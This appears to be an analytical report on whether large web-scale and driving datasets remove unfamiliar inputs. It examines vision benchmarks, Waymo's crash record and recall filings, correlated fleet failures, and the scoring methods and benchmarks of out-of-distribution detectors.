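The researchers built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 images of 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was narrower for the more accurate models. These results support the claim that scale improves performance on rare inputs, but the models of 2024 still had a gap.

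How often an object appears on the web also differs from how often it appears on the road. People photograph elephants far more often than mattresses lying in a traffic lane at dusk, so web images may prepare a model better for elephants.

### LAION-C

ImageNet-C, a standard robustness benchmark, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. It made sense as a test for models trained on clean photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search of LAION for the names of these corruptions easily found images with the same kinds of damage. A model trained on LAION has therefore probably seen blur and noise, and a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that it can handle something new. For these distortions, web-scale training has clearly reduced the range of unfamiliar inputs.

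Li and colleagues designed six replacements that should be very rare even on the web:

- *Mosaic* replaces small tiles of the photograph with other pictures of a similar colour.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the image sideways and displaces its colour channels, like a corrupted video file.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the image as short line segments, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
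- *Geometric shapes* covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and similar figures.
- *Stickers* pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- *Luminance checkerboard* changes the brightness of the image in a 14-by-14 checkerboard pattern.

The researchers grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 superclasses, such as dog, boat, chair, and car and truck. Each superclass has 273 photographs, each shown with every distortion at five strengths, for a total of 131,040 test images. They set the highest strength so that either people or a mid-sized model would do no better than guessing.

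They tested 58 models, as well as GPT-4o from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, which give text answers to questions about images. In a darkened laboratory, 19 people classified 11,400 of the images. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 superclasses. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over the five strengths. The two EVA models are large image classifiers, and the ResNet-50 is a much smaller network trained only on ImageNet.

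| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
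| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

The best model beat the best person by 12 points overall. Its lead came from the shapes, the stickers and the checkerboard. People matched or slightly beat the best models on the mosaic and glitched images, and they beat every model on the vertical lines at full strength. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind.

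This is strong evidence that modern models generalise better, since they had probably never trained on any of the six distortions. It is weaker evidence that the amount of data is the reason, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training method. One mid-sized model trained on ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection much smaller than LAION, scored 47.1%, while another of the same general type first trained on LAION scored 36.4%.

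The results also show that inputs can still be unfamiliar to a web-scale model. Li and colleagues tested a large model trained on the two-billion-image version of LAION. It correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted photographs in the 16 superclasses, but only 51.2% of images with the vertical-lines distortion. After further training on 336,000 distorted images, it got 93.6% on new images with the same distortion. The distorted images therefore still contained most of the information, and most of the loss in accuracy was due to unfamiliarity. Further training was an easy fix, but it required knowing which distortion to add.

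The comparison with people may not carry over to driving. The participants saw a single still image for a few seconds, whereas a driver watches a scene develop and can slow down. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, so a person may be unable to guess which images a model will get wrong. Some of the models' success probably came from the background, because the stickers hid about 66% of the object even at the weakest setting and about 92% at the strongest. Water in the background helps to identify a boat, but a road gives little clue to what is lying on it.

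LAION-C also covers only covariate shift, because every image belongs to one of the 16 superclasses. The researchers chose how strong to make the distortions, so the 67.5% figure does not estimate how often a deployed model would be right about unusual scenes.

### What driving models gain from more data

The largest published study of scale in driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The models take five seconds of movement as input and predict where up to eight road users, including the car itself, will go over the next 11 seconds. The researchers trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and increased computing power, model size and data together.

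The prediction loss fell smoothly with the amount of computation $C$ and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a level that more computation would not reduce. Part of $L_\infty$ may be true unpredictability, since two drivers in the same position can choose different turns. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it mostly reflects the limited dataset, the overlap between its examples and the simple description of the scene that the models receive.

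The models' inputs were a map, the traffic lights, and the positions, speeds and sizes of road users, all supplied by other software. The models did not process camera images, so the study cannot show whether scale helps a car recognise unfamiliar objects.

An average loss also reveals very little about rare scenes. Suppose rare scenes make up 0.03% of the examples, the share of miles Waymo kept when it searched its driving logs, and the loss on them is ten times the loss on ordinary scenes. They would contribute about 0.3% of the average. If more data halved the loss on ordinary scenes and did nothing for the rare ones, the average would fall by 49.85% instead of 50%, a difference too small to see on a scaling curve.

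Baniodeh and colleagues partly answered this with a closed-loop test, in which the model drives a simulated car and the scene changes in response to its driving. They chose varied and interesting scenarios, and the number of failures again fell as computation grew. But their single failure count combined collisions with cases where the model just made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. They also note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates their training data.

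In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images directly into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They tested it in regions separate from the training regions, so the test measures how well the model performs in new places. With large amounts of data, the larger of their two networks improved faster in lane keeping, lane changes and turns.

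The study's training and test sets were also deliberately matched to have the same mix of conditions. About 84% of the data was from daytime and 5% from roads with snow or ice, and 91.8% showed a car keeping to its lane. The study is therefore evidence of better generalisation to new streets in familiar conditions, but it was not designed to test unusual events.

Adding targeted examples seems to work better than adding more of everything. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which covered 30,000 hours of driving in 23 types of scenario and found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. As in Xu's experiment, the developers knew which category to add.

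Tests of rare driving situations also tend to use named categories. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* filters two years of recordings for events such as road closures, accidents and bad weather, and splits them into 500 training, 400 test and 100 validation scenarios. A model can therefore be trained on some road closures and tested on others. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports simulated driving results separately for complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. In two of its training set-ups, the overall collision rate was 5.6%, but all the collisions were at complex intersections, where the rate was 12.5%. That could be a single collision in eight runs, so the zero rates in the other categories may also come from too few runs to be reliable.

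### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Developers can try to simulate scenes that would be useful but hardly ever occur. Waymo (2026) announced a "World Model" for this purpose in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and diverse set of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control a scene with a written prompt, a layout of the road and its users, or the simulated car's own driving. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a lion, and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

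Unlike a simulator built only from a company's own recordings, the World Model can draw on events that Waymo's cars have never encountered but other people have filmed, so fewer inputs should be unfamiliar. Waymo presents the simulations as preparation for rare situations and a more demanding safety test, but in the announcement it doesn't report how much they improve driving on real roads.

Generated scenes also have to be realistic enough for a model to learn the right behaviour from them. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) warns that simulated data can drift away from real-world behaviour unless developers calibrate it carefully. Generators can also fail on concepts that are rare in their own training data. When Udandarao and colleagues prompted three image generators for some of their rarest concepts, they drew the wrong bird for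 a chuck-will's-widow and failed to produce an ocarina, a small wind instrument. Those were older generators, and such mistakes are easy to see in a picture, but an error in the simulated lidar returns from an elephant would be harder to notice if no car had ever recorded a real elephant.

When a simulator generates scenes from a prompt or a layout, somebody has to think of an event before the simulator can supply it. In *FPD-Drive* (2026), the developers specified layouts and objects by hand to make up for a shortage of turns, and 157,000 of the 158,800 generated scenes were for left or right turns. These scenes may have helped with turning, but the developers already knew that turns were scarce.

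Waymo's model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Engineers then don't have to imagine the event, but it must have been filmed.

A developer could instead let the generator produce scenes at random and search them for ones the driving software handles badly. This could uncover surprises, because a generator can combine familiar elements in ways that nobody asked for. The search might find failures like that of one of Koopman's detectors, which missed a person next to a light pole. However, random scenes will tend to follow the generator's training videos, so whatever is rare in the videos will usually be rare in the scenes. A new design of delivery robot that appears after the generator's training will be missing unless someone describes it.

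Developers could measure how much of the gap a simulator closes by freezing their library of generated scenes, letting the fleet drive for three months, and then calculating what share of the fleet's new kinds of failure already had a close match in the library. A share near 100% would be good evidence that simulation covers the failures that happen on the road before they occur. If the share were low, it would mean that the cars were still encountering events that nobody had asked the simulator to generate.

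## What large driving fleets still fail to handle

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers, but sometimes several of them have made the same mistake before the company changed the software or restricted where they drove. The best example of an unfamiliar input is a pickup truck being towed backwards, which two of the cars hit within minutes of each other. In other cases, the software detected the hazard but the car still did the wrong thing, or developers already knew the hazard well. The failures are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests for the third premise of the argument for a detector, that a deployed model will receive unfamiliar inputs.

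### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
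| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo publishes the first three rows as differences and percentages, from which the counts can be calculated. Its own crash data come from reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most and, for injury crashes, also for unreported crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

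The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US car insurers fund, reached a similar result independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that several driverless-car companies had reported and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only about 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 met this standard, since companies also had to report incidents as minor as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. Of those that met it, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

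Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, as Smart Cities Dive reports. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance variation alone. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small.

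Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the difficult situations people face, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The argument is sound for hazards as common as this. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. In a statement quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo said its car detected her immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. She had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

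The averages are much less informative about rare situations. A situation that arises once in 50 million miles would have come up about five times in the fleet's history. If a car had injured someone every time, those five crashes would be among the 183, and removing them would change the reduction from 82.1% to 82.6%.

### What a recall filing can establish

When Waymo decides that its cars have a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA. The "recall" is usually a software update that Waymo makes to its own cars. These reports are the best public evidence of what went wrong, but they are short and Waymo writes them itself. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its filings on towed vehicles, construction zones, floods and school buses, so the evidence has to come from a few sentences elsewhere in each report.

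Three kinds of failure need different remedies:

- **Unfamiliar input.** The software gives a wrong output because nothing in its training resembled the situation. An out-of-distribution detector might have raised a flag.
- **Recognised hazard, wrong response.** The software detects the hazard, but the car takes an unsafe action anyway. It already had a warning and needed a better response to it.
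- **Rule error.** A rule or priority that works elsewhere gives the wrong action in an ordinary scene. A detector has little reason to flag the scene.

### A pickup truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car was approaching from behind. The front left of the car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

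Waymo stated in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), that the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. The wheels at the rear of the pickup were turned to one side, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to this lasting misalignment. Neither document describes the predicted path. The software may have predicted, for example, that the pickup would swing back into line and clear the lane.

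The software must have detected the pickup in some form, because it predicted the pickup's motion. Waymo called the way the two vehicles moved together exceptionally rare, which makes this a strong candidate for an unfamiliar input, at least for the part of the software that predicts motion. The filing doesn't confirm this, because a hand-written assumption about how towed vehicles behave could have caused the same two collisions, and Waymo did not disclose whether its training data included anything similar.

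A detector for strange objects might have missed this scene, since it contained only two trucks. A monitor that compared each predicted position with the pickup's actual position a moment later would have had a better chance of flagging it, because the prediction kept failing for the same reason. Waymo gave no timings, so it is unknown whether that would have left time to brake.

Waymo began updating the software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024.

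### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway in two cities in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, they passed signs announcing closed ramps and entered construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and into lanes with active construction.

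Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs. A model can miss familiar objects, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van, so this perception failure doesn't necessarily mean the signs were unfamiliar. Ramp-closure signs are standard equipment, and construction zones were among the categories that Waymo's researchers searched for in the company's driving logs.

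Waymo told NHTSA that in the Bay Area cases, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. An out-of-distribution detector might have helped if the software didn't recognise the zone, but if it did and gave priority to another hazard, the mistake was in its response. Different cars may have failed for different reasons. A passenger in one of them, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), remembered that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, but a car could behave erratically in either case.

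We can't tell from Waymo's fix whether the cars failed to recognize construction zones or recognized them but gave them too little priority, because the fix addresses both. Waymo improved recognition of the zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when the software detects that they may be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a zone by mistake. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and all driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

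Slowing down on suspicion alone is close to what an out-of-distribution detector is meant to make a car do, although here the developers had named the condition in advance. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix events also did not prevent the Bay Area events a month later, which gives some support to Koopman's worry that each fix may work only for the kind of surprise that prompted it.

### Flooded roads

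During heavy rain in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater, and the current swept it away. Crews recovered it near Salado Creek four days later, according to WPXI (2026), which also reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the city on 4 April.

On a road with a 40 mph limit, a Waymo car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to the report, cars with this defect may slow down but not stop on faster roads when they detect a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross.

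The software detected the flooded road but responded wrongly, so a detector that flagged the scene as unusual would have added little. The software's estimate of the water's depth may well have been uncertain, since a camera or lidar detects the surface and not the road underneath, but that uncertainty was itself a reason to stop. It is unclear why the defect affected only faster roads. The software may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road, where traffic may hit the stopped car from behind.

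On the day of the San Antonio accident, Waymo used weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps to further limit driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. These limits shrink the operational design domain but don't improve how a car responds to floodwater it still encounters. Waymo was still developing a final remedy for that problem when it submitted the filing in May. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

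The filing's chronology starts on 20 April and omits the flooded car of 4 April. That car may have been on a slower road, outside the scope of the defect, but it was a warning about the same hazard in the same city, 16 days before the accident that led to the new limits.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while children could still be crossing.

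Waymo traced this to an interaction between two parts of its software. The cars have long had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the new predictions sometimes led the software to treat the car as blocking the bus, so the older feature moved the car on.

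The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus made a rule error, which could have happened in a familiar scene. The car had already identified the bus and begun to yield to it. The roads had not changed, but the predictions that an older software feature relied on had. A change to one component can therefore give another component a new distribution of inputs. Monitoring the camera images would not detect this, but tracking how often the software treated the car as blocking a school bus might have. Waymo found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses.

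Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The August release may not explain every case, because some may have happened before it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025 but doesn't date them all. Incidents also continued after Waymo announced its software updates. The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January 2026, the district had recorded 23 incidents in total and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine, according to Blad.

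NHTSA later opened a formal inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Repeated violations after the fix show that the interaction Waymo described was not the only cause, or that the update didn't fully correct it. They don't prove that the fix did nothing, even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, the period afterwards was longer, and schools were by then watching for the cars. A comparison per mile, or per encounter with a stopped bus, would be more informative. NHTSA is trying to identify the causes, according to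 Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Until it does, "rule error" describes the fault in the August release but not necessarily the later cases.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis also stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. WPXI mentions later criticism of how the cars behaved, but that does not establish why they stopped.

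The software might have failed to recognise an unlit traffic light as a traffic light, a perception failure possibly caused by an unfamiliar input. It might have recognised the light but followed a rule that was too cautious for a whole district without power. Or the cars might have requested human help and waited too long for an answer. Records of each car's perception output and help requests would distinguish these explanations. If the software had already detected that the cars needed help, a more sensitive detector would only have produced more requests.

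A car that stops at a dark junction may be behaving safely, but if dozens stop there at once, they can block it for everyone else, including ambulances.

### Why the cars repeat each other's mistakes

Cars running the same software have the same weaknesses. If one car misreads a sign because of how the sign looks, the next car will probably misread it too. Human drivers approaching the same closed ramp differ in eyesight, attention and experience, so one driver's mistake does not make the next driver much more likely to make it.

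Suppose 100 vehicles pass the ramp on a given day, and each has a 1% chance of driving into the closed lanes. The expected number of mistakes is one per day whether or not the vehicles share software, but the spread around that average depends on how strongly the mistakes go together. For $N$ vehicles with an individual error probability $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance of the number of mistakes is

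$$\text{Var} = N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

If drivers are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. On most days at most one driver makes the mistake, and days with more than five mistakes are very rare. The standard deviation rises to about 10 when the cars are perfectly correlated and $\rho$ is 1. No car enters the construction zone on 99 days out of 100, and all 100 cars enter it on the remaining day.

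Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Two cars with identical software approach at different speeds and angles, behind different traffic, and may receive different images. Human errors are correlated too, since black ice or a badly placed sign can cause many drivers to make the same mistake. Two Waymos hitting one pickup and seven entering closed lanes in a single day suggest a substantial correlation, but estimating it would also require the number of Waymos that passed the same places without trouble, which the filings don't include.

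Correlated mistakes do the most harm when the damage grows faster than the number of mistakes. A company with enough remote assistance staff for the usual handful of simultaneous requests can still be overwhelmed if several hundred cars need help at once. Correlation also weakens the evidence from past mileage, because the rule of three assumes that the chance of an event stays fixed, and a new release can change that chance in every car. The miles Waymo's cars drove before August 2025 did not rule out a fault that first appeared in the August release.

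Shared software has an advantage too, because one correction reaches every car. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to the whole affected fleet in a day, which no authority could do with thousands of human drivers. But Koopman and colleagues warned about correlated edge cases, in which several cars may meet a new hazard before any correction is ready. In Phoenix the second collision came minutes after the first, while the software update took nine days. In such cases a warning from the first car, such as one marking the tow truck as a hazard, would be more useful than retraining.

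Cars could share flags from an out-of-distribution detector in the same way, but three flags at one location may be little better evidence than one, because the cars also share the detector. A strange but harmless billboard that triggers a false alarm in one car will probably do so in the next two. If false alarms were instead independent, with a 5% chance in each car, all three cars would flag a harmless scene only about once in 8,000 times.

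### Whether a fleet that is safer than people needs a detector

One objection is that the crash record makes out-of-distribution detection unnecessary. If Waymo's cars already cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, the unfamiliar inputs they meet must do little harm, and a detector would mainly add false alarms. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes the related point that people should judge these vehicles by consistent data from millions of miles, not by an isolated incident or a viral video.

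He is right about how to judge whether the cars are safer than people overall, and the record is a good reason not to keep such cars off the road until their detection is perfect. But it doesn't show that detection is unnecessary, partly because Waymo achieved the record with cars that already recognise some of their own difficulties. They can contact a person for help in certain challenging or uncommon situations, which Waymo considers part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. The crash rates therefore don't show how a fleet would perform if it couldn't recognise when it needed help.

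To decide whether to add a detector, an engineer has to compare the same fleet with and without it, not the fleet with human drivers. Suppose that, over the miles in which Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, a detector would have prevented ten and caused three through needless braking. It would be worth having even though the fleet was already 82% better than people, but not if it had caused fifteen. Needless braking is a real risk, since front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, more than any other type, and Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle in the crashes they studied.

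Crash statistics also leave out much of this behaviour. None of the four recall filings reports an injury, and a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in Waymo's comparison. The construction-zone failures happened on freeways, which the comparison excludes. An opinion piece on Streetsblog argues that a robotaxi can be safer than human drivers overall and still cause serious problems in unusual situations, such as blocking emergency crews. It proposes that regulators ask for evidence that a car can recognise situations outside its normal operation and respond with a safe default action.

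The events themselves are the weaker part of the case for a detector. An out-of-distribution detector could plausibly have helped with the towed truck and perhaps with the construction zones. It would have added little in the San Antonio flood, where the software had already detected the water, and probably nothing when the August release caused cars to pass school buses. Better responses to detected hazards and more careful testing of new software would have helped more in those two cases.

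These few events can't show what share of all failures involves unfamiliar inputs, because recalls are a biased sample. A failure that several cars repeat, or that a school bus records on video, is much more likely to lead to a recall than a strange scene that one car mishandles once without consequences, and the long tail consists largely of such single cases. Some recalls also concern ordinary things. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* mentions an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles after a series of minor crashes involving obstacles in the road. To measure the share, Waymo or a regulator would have to examine a random sample of unsafe errors, including those that caused no crash, and check whether the training data contained anything similar to each one.

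## How detectors work and what they miss

The argument's fourth premise is that a detector can catch enough unfamiliar inputs, with few enough false alarms, to be useful. Published detectors come close to this for a solid object lying on an otherwise ordinary road. They do much worse when an unfamiliar object produces the same internal features as a known class. Larger models reduce this weakness but do not remove it.

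### Noticing an object without naming it

A detector can flag a deer as unfamiliar even if it is built from the same training data as a classifier that can't recognize one, because flagging is an easier task. To label the deer correctly, a network needs pictures of deer or at least a written description, while a detector needs only evidence that the image doesn't match the known classes. It can learn what those classes look like from pictures of cars, trucks and people.

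A detector can also learn what empty road looks like. Asphalt fills a large part of most driving images, so the model has an enormous number of examples to learn from. A mattress, an elephant and an overturned kayak have little in common, but each covers a patch of road. A good model of the road surface could therefore reveal thousands of rare kinds of obstacle, including kinds no developer has thought of.

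A detector can recognize an object as strange only if its measurements preserve the information that makes the object strange. Most detectors use the outputs or internal values of the same network that does the classifying. If that network learned to separate cars from trucks and ignored everything that distinguishes a deer from both, a detector that relies on those outputs or values can't recover the difference.

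### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score is one minus the softmax confidence. Researchers call the method maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{MSP}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k.$$

It works to the extent that a network spreads its probability over several classes when an image fits none of them.

The energy score uses the raw numbers $z_k$ before softmax converts them into probabilities:

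$$S_{energy}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The largest raw number dominates the sum, so the energy score is low when at least one class matches strongly and high when none does. For the earlier raw numbers of 4, 1, 1 and 0, the score is −4.1. Subtracting 10 from each of them leaves the softmax confidence at 0.89 but raises the energy score to 5.9, so energy can separate two images that MSP scores the same. But, as before, nothing in the training makes the overall level of the raw numbers informative.

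Feature-based methods go one layer further back. Just before it computes the raw numbers, a network describes the image with a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. Write this list as $h(x)$. The Mahalanobis method calculates the average list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features vary within a class. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

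$$S_{Maha}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose there are just two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. An image 5 units from the car average in the first feature scores 1, which is ordinary, but one 5 units away in the second scores 100.

The fourth approach, outlier exposure, changes the training. The developer collects sample images from outside the known classes and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them:

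$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{in}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{out}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), u)\big].$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, $u$ is an even split over the classes, and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. With four classes, the loss on an outlier is 1.39 if the network gives each class a probability of 0.25, and 2.61 if it outputs "car" with a confidence of 0.89. Training therefore pushes the network's output on outliers towards the even split, and the developer hopes the same will happen on outliers the network has never trained on.

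Outlier exposure often doesn't generalise far beyond the sample outliers. Li and colleagues tested a close relative of the method, in which the outliers get a class of their own. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the sample outliers. The network then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In a separate test, outlier exposure itself made a CIFAR-10 network better at detecting most kinds of new class, but lowered its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise shifted images of the known classes by over 10%. For a car that has to recognise pedestrians in the rain, that loss could outweigh the gain.

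New scores appear every year. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) measures how much adding a new image increases the diversity of a class's features. It reports state-of-the-art results on several image benchmarks, even with only 1% of the training data. The computation per image grows linearly with the number of features, whereas for Mahalanobis it grows with the square. That matters in a car, where the detector has to keep up with the camera. Newer scores are not necessarily better, though, as Li and colleagues note that plain MSP remains highly competitive.

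### Finding strange objects pixel by pixel

A single score for a whole image doesn't show where an unfamiliar object is, so road-anomaly detectors usually build on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road", "car" or "sky" to every pixel. Zhao (2024) explains in *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* that existing methods give each pixel an anomaly score, typically derived from the network's class probabilities at that pixel. A patch of high-scoring pixels marks the suspected object.

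Two benchmarks dominate this work. Both treat Cityscapes, a collection of German-style urban street scenes with 19 labelled classes, as the familiar data. Blum (2019), in *Fishyscapes*, describes two test sets:

- *Static* pastes foreign objects into Cityscapes images.
- *Lost & Found* uses real photographs of road hazards, which other researchers took with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes.

Pasted objects can leave traces, such as unnatural edges or lighting, and a detector might respond to those traces rather than to the unfamiliar object. *Segment Me If You Can* (Chan, Lis and colleagues) avoids this by using only real images. It has an Anomaly Track, where objects outside the Cityscapes classes can appear anywhere in the picture, and an Obstacle Track, where the task is to find anything on the road that isn't drivable surface. The Obstacle Track is the closest to testing whether a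 detector can notice an object without identifying it, since the detector doesn't even have to decide whether the obstacle belongs to a known class.

AUROC makes detectors look better than they are here because anomalies cover so few pixels. In an image of two million pixels, a lost crate might cover 4,000. A detector that finds 90% of the crate's pixels and flags only 1% of the others will flag 3,600 pixels correctly and about 20,000 wrongly, so only about 15% of the flagged pixels belong to the crate. Researchers therefore prefer average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds that detect from a few to all of the anomalous pixels.

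On this measure, progress has been fast. The journal paper *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* concluded that anomaly detection was "far from solved even for ordinary situations". According to *OoDDINO* (2025), average precision on Static has since risen from 27% with MSP to 92% with RPL (2023) and 95% with OoDDINO itself. On Lost & Found, the Mahalanobis method scored 57%, RPL 71% and OoDDINO 93%. With thresholds that catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, RPL wrongly flagged 2.5% of the ordinary ones and OoDDINO 0.06% (this is FPR95 with the roles reversed). In a two-million-pixel image, that is about 50,000 wrongly flagged pixels for RPL and about 1,200 for OoDDINO.

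Wizwand's third-party list of published results for SegmentMeIfYouCan, which is not the official leaderboard, gives best average precisions of 94.2% on the Obstacle Track and 96.3% on the Anomaly Track. The OoDDINO figures come from the method's own developers. Researchers have used the same few test sets to choose between methods for years, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new roads.

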